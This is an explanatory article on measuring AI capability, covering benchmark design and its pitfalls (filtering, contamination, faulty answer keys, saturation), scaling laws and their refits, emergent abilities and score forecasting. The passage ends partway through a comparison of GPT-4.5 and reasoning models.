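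BIG-bench (2022) brought together more than 200 tasks from some 450 contributors to test a wider range of abilities than any one exam could. It became the main source of claims about emergent abilities, which appear abruptly in larger models. Suzgun and colleagues then selected 23 tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater. When they prompted OpenAI's Codex to reason step by step before answering, it beat the average rater on 17 of them. The original scores therefore depended partly on how the questions were asked.

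Professional exams are easier to interpret than research benchmarks because everyone knows roughly what a pass means. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of candidates. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, traced the percentile to a comparison with people who sat the exam in February. Many February candidates are repeating the exam after failing in July, and these repeaters score well below candidates overall. GPT-4 came below the 69th percentile when compared with a July group. Martínez put it at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and about the 48th among those who passed. Its essay score was at about the 15th percentile of those who passed.

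None of these figures requires a change in GPT-4's answers, only in the people it is compared with.

GPQA raised the difficulty of questions to doctoral level. FrontierMath, which the research institute Epoch AI introduced in 2024, set even harder questions in mathematics. Mathematicians wrote new problems for it, with answers, such as numbers, that a program can check and a model is unlikely to guess. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to early postdoctoral level, and Tier 4, added in July 2025, consists of research-level problems. Models solved under 2% of the original problems at launch. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved about 40% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 15% of Tier 4. Nine months later GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version of Tier 4, according to the technology outlet QbitAI (2026) in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Some newer tests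 instead use unsolved mathematical problems, which have no answer key.

### An exam that began by discarding what models could answer

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) aimed to build a broad academic test that models of the time would fail. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI asked specialists around the world for questions with short, checkable answers that a quick web search would not find. One question is who Jason's maternal great-grandfather was in Greek mythology. Others require knowledge of anatomy or advanced mechanics.

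The team tested every submitted question on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), there were more than 70,000 attempted submissions. The models failed to answer about 13,000 of them, and 2,500 questions remained after specialists reviewed those. In April 2025, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), the team also removed errors outside readers had found and questions that a model got right only when it could search the web. The team also keeps a private set of questions to check whether models have become too well adapted to the public ones.

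This procedure makes the launch score almost impossible to interpret as a level of ability. Suppose a model always answers 500 questions in a pool of 1,000 correctly, gets another 300 right one time in five, and never gets the remaining 200. Its expected score is 56%. If every question it answers correctly on one attempt is then discarded, about 440 remain, including 240 that it sometimes gets right. On a second attempt it answers about 48 of those 240 correctly and scores about 11%, although neither the model nor any question has changed.

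The exam's launch scores fit that pattern. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 8.3%. Scale AI itself cautioned that the models' few correct answers in its final round of testing, under 10%, might be due to random variation. Low scores at launch showed that the filter had worked, but they are not evidence that models knew 8% of what specialists know. Specialists score around 90% in their own fields, according to Live Science, but the comparison is uneven because the team removed the questions that models found easy but not those that people found easy.

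Filtering can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models can each answer half the questions in a pool, but different halves. If the filter uses only the first model, that model will score zero on the remaining questions and the other will score 100%. The team used several models, and their knowledge overlaps heavily, so the effect will be much smaller. It also matters less as models improve. Nobody filtered the questions against the models of 2026, so a 20-point difference between two of those models reflects a real difference in how well they answer this kind of question.

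Scores have risen quickly, though a little more slowly than some people expected. Within weeks of the exam's launch, OpenAI's deep research tool, which can search the web, passed 26%. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) thought models could saturate the exam within 12 months. A year later, the highest score Live Science reported was 48.4%, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests language models, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 59.1% in September 2026.

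That month the exam's makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes it as half reasoning and half knowledge, and now lists the full exam among its legacy tests. Claude Fable 5.2 has scored about 80% on the subset and GPT-6.2 Astra about 72%. They also rank first and second, respectively, in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The increase from 59% to 80% does not measure progress between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, because the questions also changed.

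### Contamination

Yang and colleagues (2023) deliberately contaminated a model's training data to show how much this can raise a score. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded MMLU questions, and it scored 85.9%, about the same as GPT-4. A search of the training data for exact copies of the test questions would have missed the reworded ones.

It is harder to establish how much contamination inflates the scores of models trained in good faith. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI (2024) wrote 1,205 new problems, GSM1k, to match GSM8K in difficulty, number of steps and size of answers. Some model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K questions tended to drop further, as one would expect if they had partly memorised the questions. But the strongest models of the time dropped little or not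 at all, and even the most affected models could solve many of the new problems. Contamination therefore explains part of some models' GSM8K scores, but very little of the general rise in scores.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index, an average over nine benchmarks, so that 60% of the weight falls on tests with private questions or hidden answers. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reported that the gap between the leading model and the best model with downloadable weights, or weights promised for release, then grew from 3 points to 12. ITHome attributes this to the removal of gains that developers had made by optimising for public questions. The wider gap probably shouldn't be read as evidence of contamination, because the new index also contains different and harder tasks, and the gap was especially wide on HLE-Diamond (68% against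 37%), which Artificial Analysis does not list as private.

Keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from checking them, and it doesn't always keep them from the companies whose models are tested. In January 2025, after OpenAI had announced that its o3 model scored about 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for much of the benchmark and had access to a large part of its problems and solutions. When Epoch tested the publicly released version of o3, it scored about 10%. Readers couldn't tell from the two scores whether contamination explained the drop, because the released model was a different version and OpenAI had probably let the earlier one compute for longer.

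### Wrong answer keys and the false ceiling

Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had people recheck 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. They estimated that about 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain an error, and 57% of those in virology. Some have the wrong answer in the key, and others are unclear or have more than one right answer.

If the answer key to a 1,000-question test is wrong on 60 questions, a system that answers every question correctly scores only 94%. Suppose a second system gets 98% of the other 940 questions right, which is about 921. On half of the 60 faulty questions it also gives the wrong answer that the key requires, perhaps because the key was in its training data or because it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the question. Its total is 951, or 95%, which ranks it above the perfect system. When scores are near the ceiling, an improvement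 may therefore mean that a model reproduces more of the key's errors.

Correcting the answer key can make a test useful again after it seemed to have stopped distinguishing between models. Vendrow and colleagues at MIT (2025) rechecked GSM8K, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had each made 45 errors. After they removed ambiguous problems and corrected wrong answers in the key, Claude made 2 errors and Llama 17. The two models had looked equal because faults in the test accounted for most of their apparent mistakes.

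Errors are more likely to get through when questions are hard, because fewer people can check them. The filter used for Humanity's Last Exam makes this worse, because a model that correctly answers a question with a wrong answer key appears to have failed, and the question passes. If only 3% of the 70,000 submissions (2,100 questions) had a wrong answer key and models "failed" all of them, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that passed the filter and went to reviewers.

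They did not find all the errors. Skarlinski and colleagues at FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicts about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only questions in chemistry and biology. The exam's team partly replicated the result and started a version of the exam that it revises continually. If the estimate is roughly right, specialists in those subjects could have scored 90% only by giving the same wrong answers, so either the 90% figure or the 30% estimate is misleading.

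FrontierMath had similar trouble despite review by mathematicians. In June 2026 Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the errors did not change the final answer, so a perfect system could have scored above 58% before the update. Still, the errors make earlier scores, including the launch score for Tier 4, an uncertain guide to what models could solve at the time. People found many of the errors only once models were good enough that a disagreement with the answer key was worth investigating.

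### Saturation and what the questions stand for

Akhtar and colleagues found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated. Older benchmarks were more often saturated, and those put together by specialists lasted longer than those written by crowd workers. Keeping the test questions hidden made no clear difference. If contamination were the main reason that models reach the ceiling, hidden tests should have lasted longer, so this is some evidence that most of the rise in scores is real improvement at the kind of task tested. It isn't conclusive, since models can also learn from public practice questions that resemble the hidden ones.

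Replacing saturated tests lets evaluators keep distinguishing the best models, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. If models score 92% on one test and 59% on its successor, we can't tell whether ability rose or fell. Artificial Analysis's legacy list includes GPQA Diamond, MATH-500 (the 500-problem version of MATH), a harder edition of MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam. Evaluators can also learn more from a saturated test by reading transcripts of the models' work, which may show differences that the scores do not.

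A harder test can still have weak construct validity. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only about half offered any evidence of validity and just 16% used statistical tests to compare models. On a test of 200 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so many apparent leads in rankings may be due to chance.

An experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) shows what low validity looks like in practice. They turned GSM8K problems into templates and changed the names and numbers, which altered many models' scores although the problems required the same reasoning. They then added remarks that did not affect the answer. When a problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five were smaller than average, some models subtracted five. Such remarks reduced accuracy by up to 65%. The models tested were those available in 2024,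 and some of the remarks might confuse a hurried person too, but they would not usually mislead a pupil who has the skill GSM8K is supposed to measure.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

Most of these benchmarks count how many hard questions a model gets right on one attempt. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) instead wrote 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge and tested whether models could answer them correctly every time. One question shows a row of coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

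The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model attempts them repeatedly. A lenient score credits a family if the model succeeds at least once, while a strict score requires it to succeed consistently across attempts and variants. The top five of the 18 models got between 96% and 98% of individual answers right and 100% on the lenient score, but averaged 85.8% on the strict one. Across all 18, the gap between lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

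Some of that gap is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time on each of four questions, with independent errors, will get all four right only about 89% of the time. The gap still matters, because someone who wants to automate a job with four such steps cares about the 89%, and a benchmark that reports the best of several attempts doesn't show that figure.

The scores don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions, though, because Kelly and colleagues selected these questions much as Humanity's Last Exam did. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if a failure would seem absurd in such a capable system. The test does show that such questions exist, and that good models sometimes get them wrong even though they can answer them. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, and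 longer reasoning helped much less there than it did with text.

According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models had improved significantly on the test over the previous six months, and Google was already asking the public for everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

### Whether an exam that works for people works for models

Writers at the University of Sydney (2026) accept that a good bar exam result is a reasonable sign that a student will make a competent lawyer, but not that an AI system will. The exam's designers meant it for people, and the understanding a person needs to pass carries over to the job.

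There is good reason to expect a difference, similar to the one Legg and Hutter gave about IQ tests. A person who can analyse an unfamiliar legal problem on paper can almost certainly remember what a client said last week, so bar exams don't test for that. A model may be unable to remember such things, as GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage suggests.

Exam scores still provide some information about models. A model that scores 95% on MATH is much more likely to get an engineering calculation right than one that scores 7%, regardless of how much either understands. Scale AI, one of the makers of Humanity's Last Exam, says that a high score on it would show expert-level performance on closed-ended academic questions, but would not by itself suggest an ability to do research independently.

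Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two uses of a score, which are to rank models and to infer that a model is as competent as a person with the same score. To test whether the bar exam ranks models well, researchers could give many models both the exam and a sample of real legal work, have lawyers mark the work without knowing which model produced it, and compare the two rankings. Even if the rankings agreed well, that wouldn't justify equating a model with a person who got the same score. Every model might do worse at the legal work than a lawyer with the same exam result, and the exam could still rank the models correctly. GPT-4's result gives some reason to expect this, since it did worst on the essays, which are closer to lawyers' daily work than multiple-choice questions are.

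## Training experiments: what more parameters, data and computation do

Developers usually change the training text, the training methods and the prompts along with the size of a model, so rising benchmark scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from scale. In a training experiment, researchers build many models in the same way and vary only the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute. These experiments show very clearly that greater scale lowers loss, but much less clearly which abilities come with a lower loss.

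### From scale to loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, falling by about 5% with each doubling, provided that the models had enough data and training. Arranging the same number of parameters in very different shapes changed the loss by only a few percent.

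Each doubling of the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, so halving the loss takes about 13 doublings, or roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. On the corresponding curve for compute, it takes about a million times as much compute. The curves cannot continue forever, because they lead to a loss of zero, and no model could predict every word that people write. Kaplan and colleagues expected them to flatten eventually.

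Kaplan's team also advised developers with ten times the compute to make a model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, both learned from about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that such models were trained on far too little text for their size. They trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. They attributed part of the disagreement to the schedule for shrinking the adjustments made to a model during training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every amount of text, which made the shorter runs perform worse than they could have.

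To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher and had a quarter of the parameters, but it did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points higher than Gopher. Parameter count alone was therefore already a poor measure of ability in 2022.

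They summarised their experiments in a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- L is the loss, in nats per token.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having limited data.

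Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the parameter term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the loss is about 1.94. For Gopher, the terms are 0.052 and 0.251, and the loss is 1.99. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lower the loss by 0.031, but its smaller amount of training text raises it by 0.088.

A model with ten times as many parameters as Chinchilla, trained on ten times as much data, would need a hundred times the compute. Its loss would be about 1.81, which is 0.12 nats lower than Chinchilla's. It would therefore give the actual next token a probability about 13% higher on geometric average. Another hundredfold increase in compute would lower the loss by only 0.06 nats.

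### How far to trust the curve

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that those constants were wrong. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph, then fitted the formula again:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these constants, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97, and ten times the parameters and data would reduce it to about 1.89. The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up, as one of Chinchilla's lead authors later confirmed. The published paper also rounded an exponent, which made the fit even worse. For Chinchilla's computing budget, the original constants imply that about 70 tokens per parameter is best, while the corrected constants imply about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used.

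The advice to use roughly 20 tokens per parameter has held up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published sizes of the Chinchilla models differed by up to 15.2% from the sizes implied by their described architectures. The recommended ratio stayed near 20 whichever sizes they used.

Long extrapolations are less reliable. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic errors in another of Hoffmann's three fitting methods, one that many other researchers have adopted. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows that more flexible statistical methods fit the Chinchilla data better than the formula does, though they lead to a similar recommended balance of parameters and data. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. On one large set of training runs, its error when extrapolated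 to larger models is about a third of the original formula's, but the two errors are almost the same for the longest extrapolation.

The uncertainty affects estimates of how much room for improvement remains. Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 nats above the floor, E, with the original constants and 0.16 with the corrected ones, though both sets come from largely the same experiments. The floor also describes one collection of text, split into tokens in one way, so it doesn't measure perfect intelligence. A collection with more predictable text would have a lower floor.

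Larger models also need less text to reach the same loss. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. According to the formula, a model ten times its size would reach the same loss after about 580 billion tokens with the original constants, or about 390 billion with the corrected ones. Kaplan and colleagues had observed this effect directly. It is relevant to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, although the skill here is predicting text of the kind the model trained on, and Chollet's definition concerns new tasks.

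### Prediction as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. A coding program can use the model's probabilities to store each token in about as many bits as the model's loss on that token, measured in bits. Another program with a copy of the model can recover the text exactly. An average loss of 1.94 nats per token is about 2.8 bits, so a program using Chinchilla could store a thousand tokens in about 2,800 bits. A loss of 1.81 nats would reduce this to about 2,600.

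Compression gives a reason to expect that better prediction requires broader ability. A program can store text in less space only by exploiting regularities in the text, and many of these come from the world the text describes. For example, there are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, more than ten times the number of parameters in Chinchilla. A model of that size can't keep all their sums in a table, but it could learn a procedure for addition.

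Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a general version of this argument in 2023. Predicting the next token well, he said, means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) calls this the compression hypothesis and mentions some experiments that support it. In one, Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, which influenced the moves it predicted.

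In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model's skill with text carries over to other kinds of data. Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG and FLAC, the standard formats for images and sound, compressed them to 58.5% and 30.3%. These percentages exclude the size of the model itself, which takes up far more space than most people's collections of photographs or recordings.

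The result for sound does not extend to most other recordings. In *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026), Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters compressed nearly every collection, including music and birdsong, less well than FLAC. On one set of bird recordings, FLAC compressed the files about sixfold and the language models about fourfold. The language models clearly beat FLAC on one collection, of spoken digits. Both Llama models are smaller than Chinchilla, so size may explain some of the difference from the earlier result, but the experiment is evidence against assuming that a text model predicts every kind of data well.

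The compression argument is also little help in explaining any particular improvement. A perfect predictor would need to know a great deal about the world, but real models are far from perfect and can lower their loss by learning spelling, set phrases or the names of minor celebrities. A 0.01-nat fall in loss could come from any of these or from better reasoning.

### People at the same task

*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) reports two experiments in which people predicted the next token in ordinary web text. They did worse than GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, both in how often their first guess was right and in perplexity.

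Small language models therefore did better on this task than the people in the experiments. But GPT-2 Large could not reliably do long addition or follow a simple instruction, though most of those people could. Ranking general intelligence by loss would put GPT-2 Large above them, so a superhuman loss is not evidence of superhuman general ability.

People lost because they don't practise guessing tokens and have less general knowledge. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that language models store more of this knowledge than any person, which helps them predict names and facts. A model can therefore be better than people at predicting tokens without being better at reasoning.

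The same paper shows how a model can predict nearly every token correctly and still fail at a task that requires planning. Several chains of numbered points lead out from a centre, and the model has to write the route from the centre to a given endpoint. During training it is always given the correct route so far, so it can predict each later point by following the chain. It learns this shortcut but never learns to choose the right chain at the start. With five chains, its loss is close to zero on every token except one, and it reaches the right endpoint about one time in five.

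### Whether a model can surpass the people it learned from

Language models are trained to predict text that was mostly written by people, but this task does not limit them to the writers' level of ability. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Scientists can run an experiment and write down what happened, but a model that predicts the result from the paper's description of the experiment has to know the answer in advance, which is harder. The task therefore rewards ability beyond the writers' own, though it doesn't follow that training produces that ability.

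Zhang and colleagues found a modest case in which a model outperforms the people it learned from. For *Transcendence* (2024), they trained a model on chess games by players rated at most 1,000. The model played at a level of around 1,500 when it always chose the move to which it gave the highest probability. Suppose 40% of weak players find the best move in some position, and the rest split evenly among three mistakes. A model that has learned these frequencies will give the best move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.2. If it picks moves at random in these proportions, it plays like a typical member of the group, but if it always picks the most probable move, it avoids all three mistakes.

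A model trained to imitate chess players can surpass them only if they make different mistakes. If 60% of them fall into the same trap in a position, the model will fall into it every time. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on players rated up to 1,500, and it did not surpass them, which they attribute to less variety in the games. A model can exceed every individual it learned from by combining what they know, but chess experts were already far stronger than 1,500, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could surpass the best experts this way. Reinforcement learning offers another way, because it can reward a correct answer that nobody has written down.

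### Abilities that appear suddenly

Even if lower loss brings new abilities, they may appear suddenly. Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Their examples included short addition, subtraction and multiplication problems. Small versions of GPT-3 got almost none of them right, but the score rose steeply at 13 billion parameters. In Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at 68 billion. If important abilities develop like this, researchers can't predict a larger model's abilities by testing smaller ones.

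Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens, all of which must be right, and the model is equally likely to get each of them right, independently of the others:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
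| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

As models grow, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the score for complete answers stays low for a long time, then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a 0.1% chance of success on each question will usually score zero on a 200-question test, so the ability appears absent. As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recount, the apparent jumps in the GPT models' arithmetic disappeared when Schaeffer's team counted how many tokens of each answer were wrong. The team also made abilities seem to emerge in image-processing models by choosing a suitable score.

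A smooth score isn't always better, though. A bank transfer requires the whole account number, so nine correct digits out of ten are useless. Partial credit can also go to a model that lacks the skill. A model that can't add might use a simple shortcut to get the first and last digits of a sum right and guess the rest. Still, the reply does establish that a sudden rise in a score needn't reflect a sudden change in the model.

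It doesn't explain every case. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes on the same text and tested them repeatedly during training. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K stayed near the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so there is no chain of tokens to produce the effect in the table. The threshold also remained when they used a smooth score based on the probability a model gave to the correct option. The threshold on MMLU may partly reflect the multiple-choice format, since a model has to learn to match letters with answers before it can show what it knows.

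Models of different sizes did about equally well at the same loss, so loss was a better predictor than parameter count of when the scores would rise. The figure of 2.2 applies only to that text and that way of splitting it into tokens.

### Forecasting test scores

Forecasts are a demanding test of the link between loss and ability because they can turn out wrong. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Predicting how well a model will do on a particular task has been much harder.

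*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable improvement. After a simple mathematical transformation of the loss, scores closely followed the straight line expected from the earlier study on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, scores rose suddenly, rose and then fell, fell as models improved, showed no trend or varied erratically.

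Larger models sometimes score lower because good prediction can conflict with the task. In one example from a competition to find such cases, the model must end a quote with the word "heavy", and the quote begins "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models are more likely to have learned the proverb well and to complete it with "fonder". On some tasks of this kind, scores rise again with even larger models.

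The 39% excludes some tasks on which scale helps, because a task on which scores rise suddenly counts as a failure even though models improve at it. Testing models with a narrow range of losses can also hide a trend. Lourie and colleagues found no trend on a set of yes-or-no questions in one group of models, but a clear one in another group whose losses covered a wider range.

Their other results are stronger evidence against loss as a general measure. Among models with the same loss on ordinary web text, those trained on one text collection, RedPajama, answered conversational questions better than those trained on another, C4, but the order was reversed among models with the same loss on computer code. Ranking models by loss can therefore give different results depending on the text used to measure it.

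Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, showed that the training text matters even when compute is equal. They trained two series of models with the same architecture on different mixtures of the same sources, and the two series got different scores on tests of common sense and reasoning. Among released models, too, those with similar losses had different scores on MMLU. Ge's team blamed the averaging, since it gives every token the same importance. They trained a program to give more weight to the tokens that best predicted success on each benchmark, and the weighted loss then predicted scores to within a few percentage points. But because they chose the weights to match benchmark scores, the weighted loss is no longer a measure independent of benchmarks. (Another approach replaces loss with a few dimensions derived from the benchmark scores of many models.)

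Loss is a much better guide to ability when models are trained on the same text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that models with the same training data and the same loss had the same abilities, even if they differed in size, architecture, training settings or the way they split text into tokens. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on this finding to infer ability from loss. The finding fits the earlier results, in which the text differed between the mixtures in Ge's experiment and between the collections in the 2025 study. A developer can therefore use loss to compare two models in the same series, but not to compare a model with a rival's, which will have learned from different data.

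*Small-Scale Experiments* also offers an explanation for why small models have been poor guides to large ones. Small models are more sensitive to the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the size of the adjustments that training makes to a model. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying 4 or 16 combinations per size gave no usable scaling law for models of 4 to 34 million parameters, but trying 256 gave an accurate one.

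If researchers try only a few settings at every size, small models will fall further short of their best than large ones, and the resulting curve will exaggerate the effect of size. But the largest model in these experiments had only 268 million parameters, and Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors grow in long extrapolations.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to predict a language model's later scores from the first 20% of its training run, instead of using a simple formula. The input includes the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula, even though the formula used the true later values of the loss.

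Some of that accuracy is easy to achieve, because many of the scores barely change. On MMLU, always predicting the average score from earlier runs gave an error of only 3.9 points. A version of the forecaster that used only the model's past scores did better on eight of ten well-known benchmarks than a version that also used average loss. So for forecasting a particular test score, average loss added nothing useful to earlier results on the same test, while the losses on individual tokens did help.

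Small models usually score zero on hard tests, and scores that are all zero can't be used to predict how larger models will do. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by showing the models part of a worked solution. In one version, a model sees the first part and has to finish it. In another, it sees the whole solution with some of the words hidden. Scores rise smoothly as the amount of help increases, and extra help has much the same effect as extra scale. If seeing half the solution raises the score as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, then a small model's score with half the solution estimates what a model with a hundred times the compute would score without help.

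Van Adrichem's team tested the method on Delphi, a series of models with between 447 million and 25 billion parameters. On GSM8K, models in the series score close to zero until their training compute reaches 10^22 FLOP, and the largest, at 10^23 FLOP, scores 25.9%. The team predicted that score to within 3 percentage points using only models with at most 10^20 FLOP. For this forecast, a stronger model that had seen the solution helped the smaller model by influencing its choice of each word. A standard forecast from the same models was 13 points too low. Over several series of models and three benchmarks, the method reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

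This is good evidence that some abilities develop gradually, below the level an ordinary test can detect, even though they seem to appear suddenly. The evidence comes from mathematics and academic questions with known answers, and van Adrichem and colleagues left out combinations of models and tests on which every model scored zero or no model did. The method also needs a worked solution or a stronger model to provide the help. Neither exists for a problem that no person or machine has solved, so the method can't be used in this form to predict when models will solve problems that are beyond people.

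### Which abilities, and when

The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask what evidence could count against the hypothesis that scale produces ability. They distinguish two versions of it. The weak version is that loss falls as a power law when compute increases. Experiments could refute this, for instance by showing that loss stops falling. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider it uninteresting by itself, because people care about loss mainly for what it implies about ability.

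Even the weak version is easy to refute only if its supporters fix the constants in advance. The formula from the Chinchilla experiments includes a floor on the loss, which researchers can raise to fit a flatter curve. A loss that stopped falling at 1.8 would contradict the formula with its original constants, but 1.8 is slightly below the floor given by the corrected ones.

The strong version of the hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge abruptly and unpredictably as loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no result could refute this version, because it doesn't say which abilities will emerge or at what scale. If a larger model gains an ability, supporters can count that as a success, and if it doesn't, they can say the ability needs more scale. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want researchers to publish their predictions and methods before an experiment, and to use several kinds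 of score so that a jump can't depend on just one.

The Delphi forecast shows that a precise prediction about scale is possible. It specified the test, the amount of compute and the expected score, and it would have been wrong if the largest model had scored 5% or 60%. But a correct forecast for GSM8K supports only the claim that scale improves performance on school mathematics problems. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt that researchers yet know which tests would support a broader claim, since tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines. A prediction about general ability would have to cover many unrelated kinds of task and specify in advance how much scale each should need and how many failures would refute it.

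## Comparisons of released models: when size stopped explaining the gains

Unlike the models in a training experiment, released models differ in size, training text, post-training and amount of reasoning all at once, and developers often don't publish the details. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, has about a ninth of the parameters of the older Llama 2 70B. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) points out that the two perform about equally well. But Meta trained the smaller model on about seven times as much text, so the two used similar amounts of compute, and the comparison doesn't show that parameter count is unimportant.

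The effects of these differences also depend on one another. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that models with a billion parameters kept improving as their pretraining text grew to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and only about as well as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. *EvoLM* (2025) reports that when models were pretrained on 80 billion tokens and then post-trained, one with 1 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 4 billion.

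### GPT-4.5, o1 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after pretraining it with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. A few months earlier it had released its first reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. By OpenAI's own figures, the two approaches helped with different tasks. On the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87.3%. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 got 62.5% right and o3-mini 15%.

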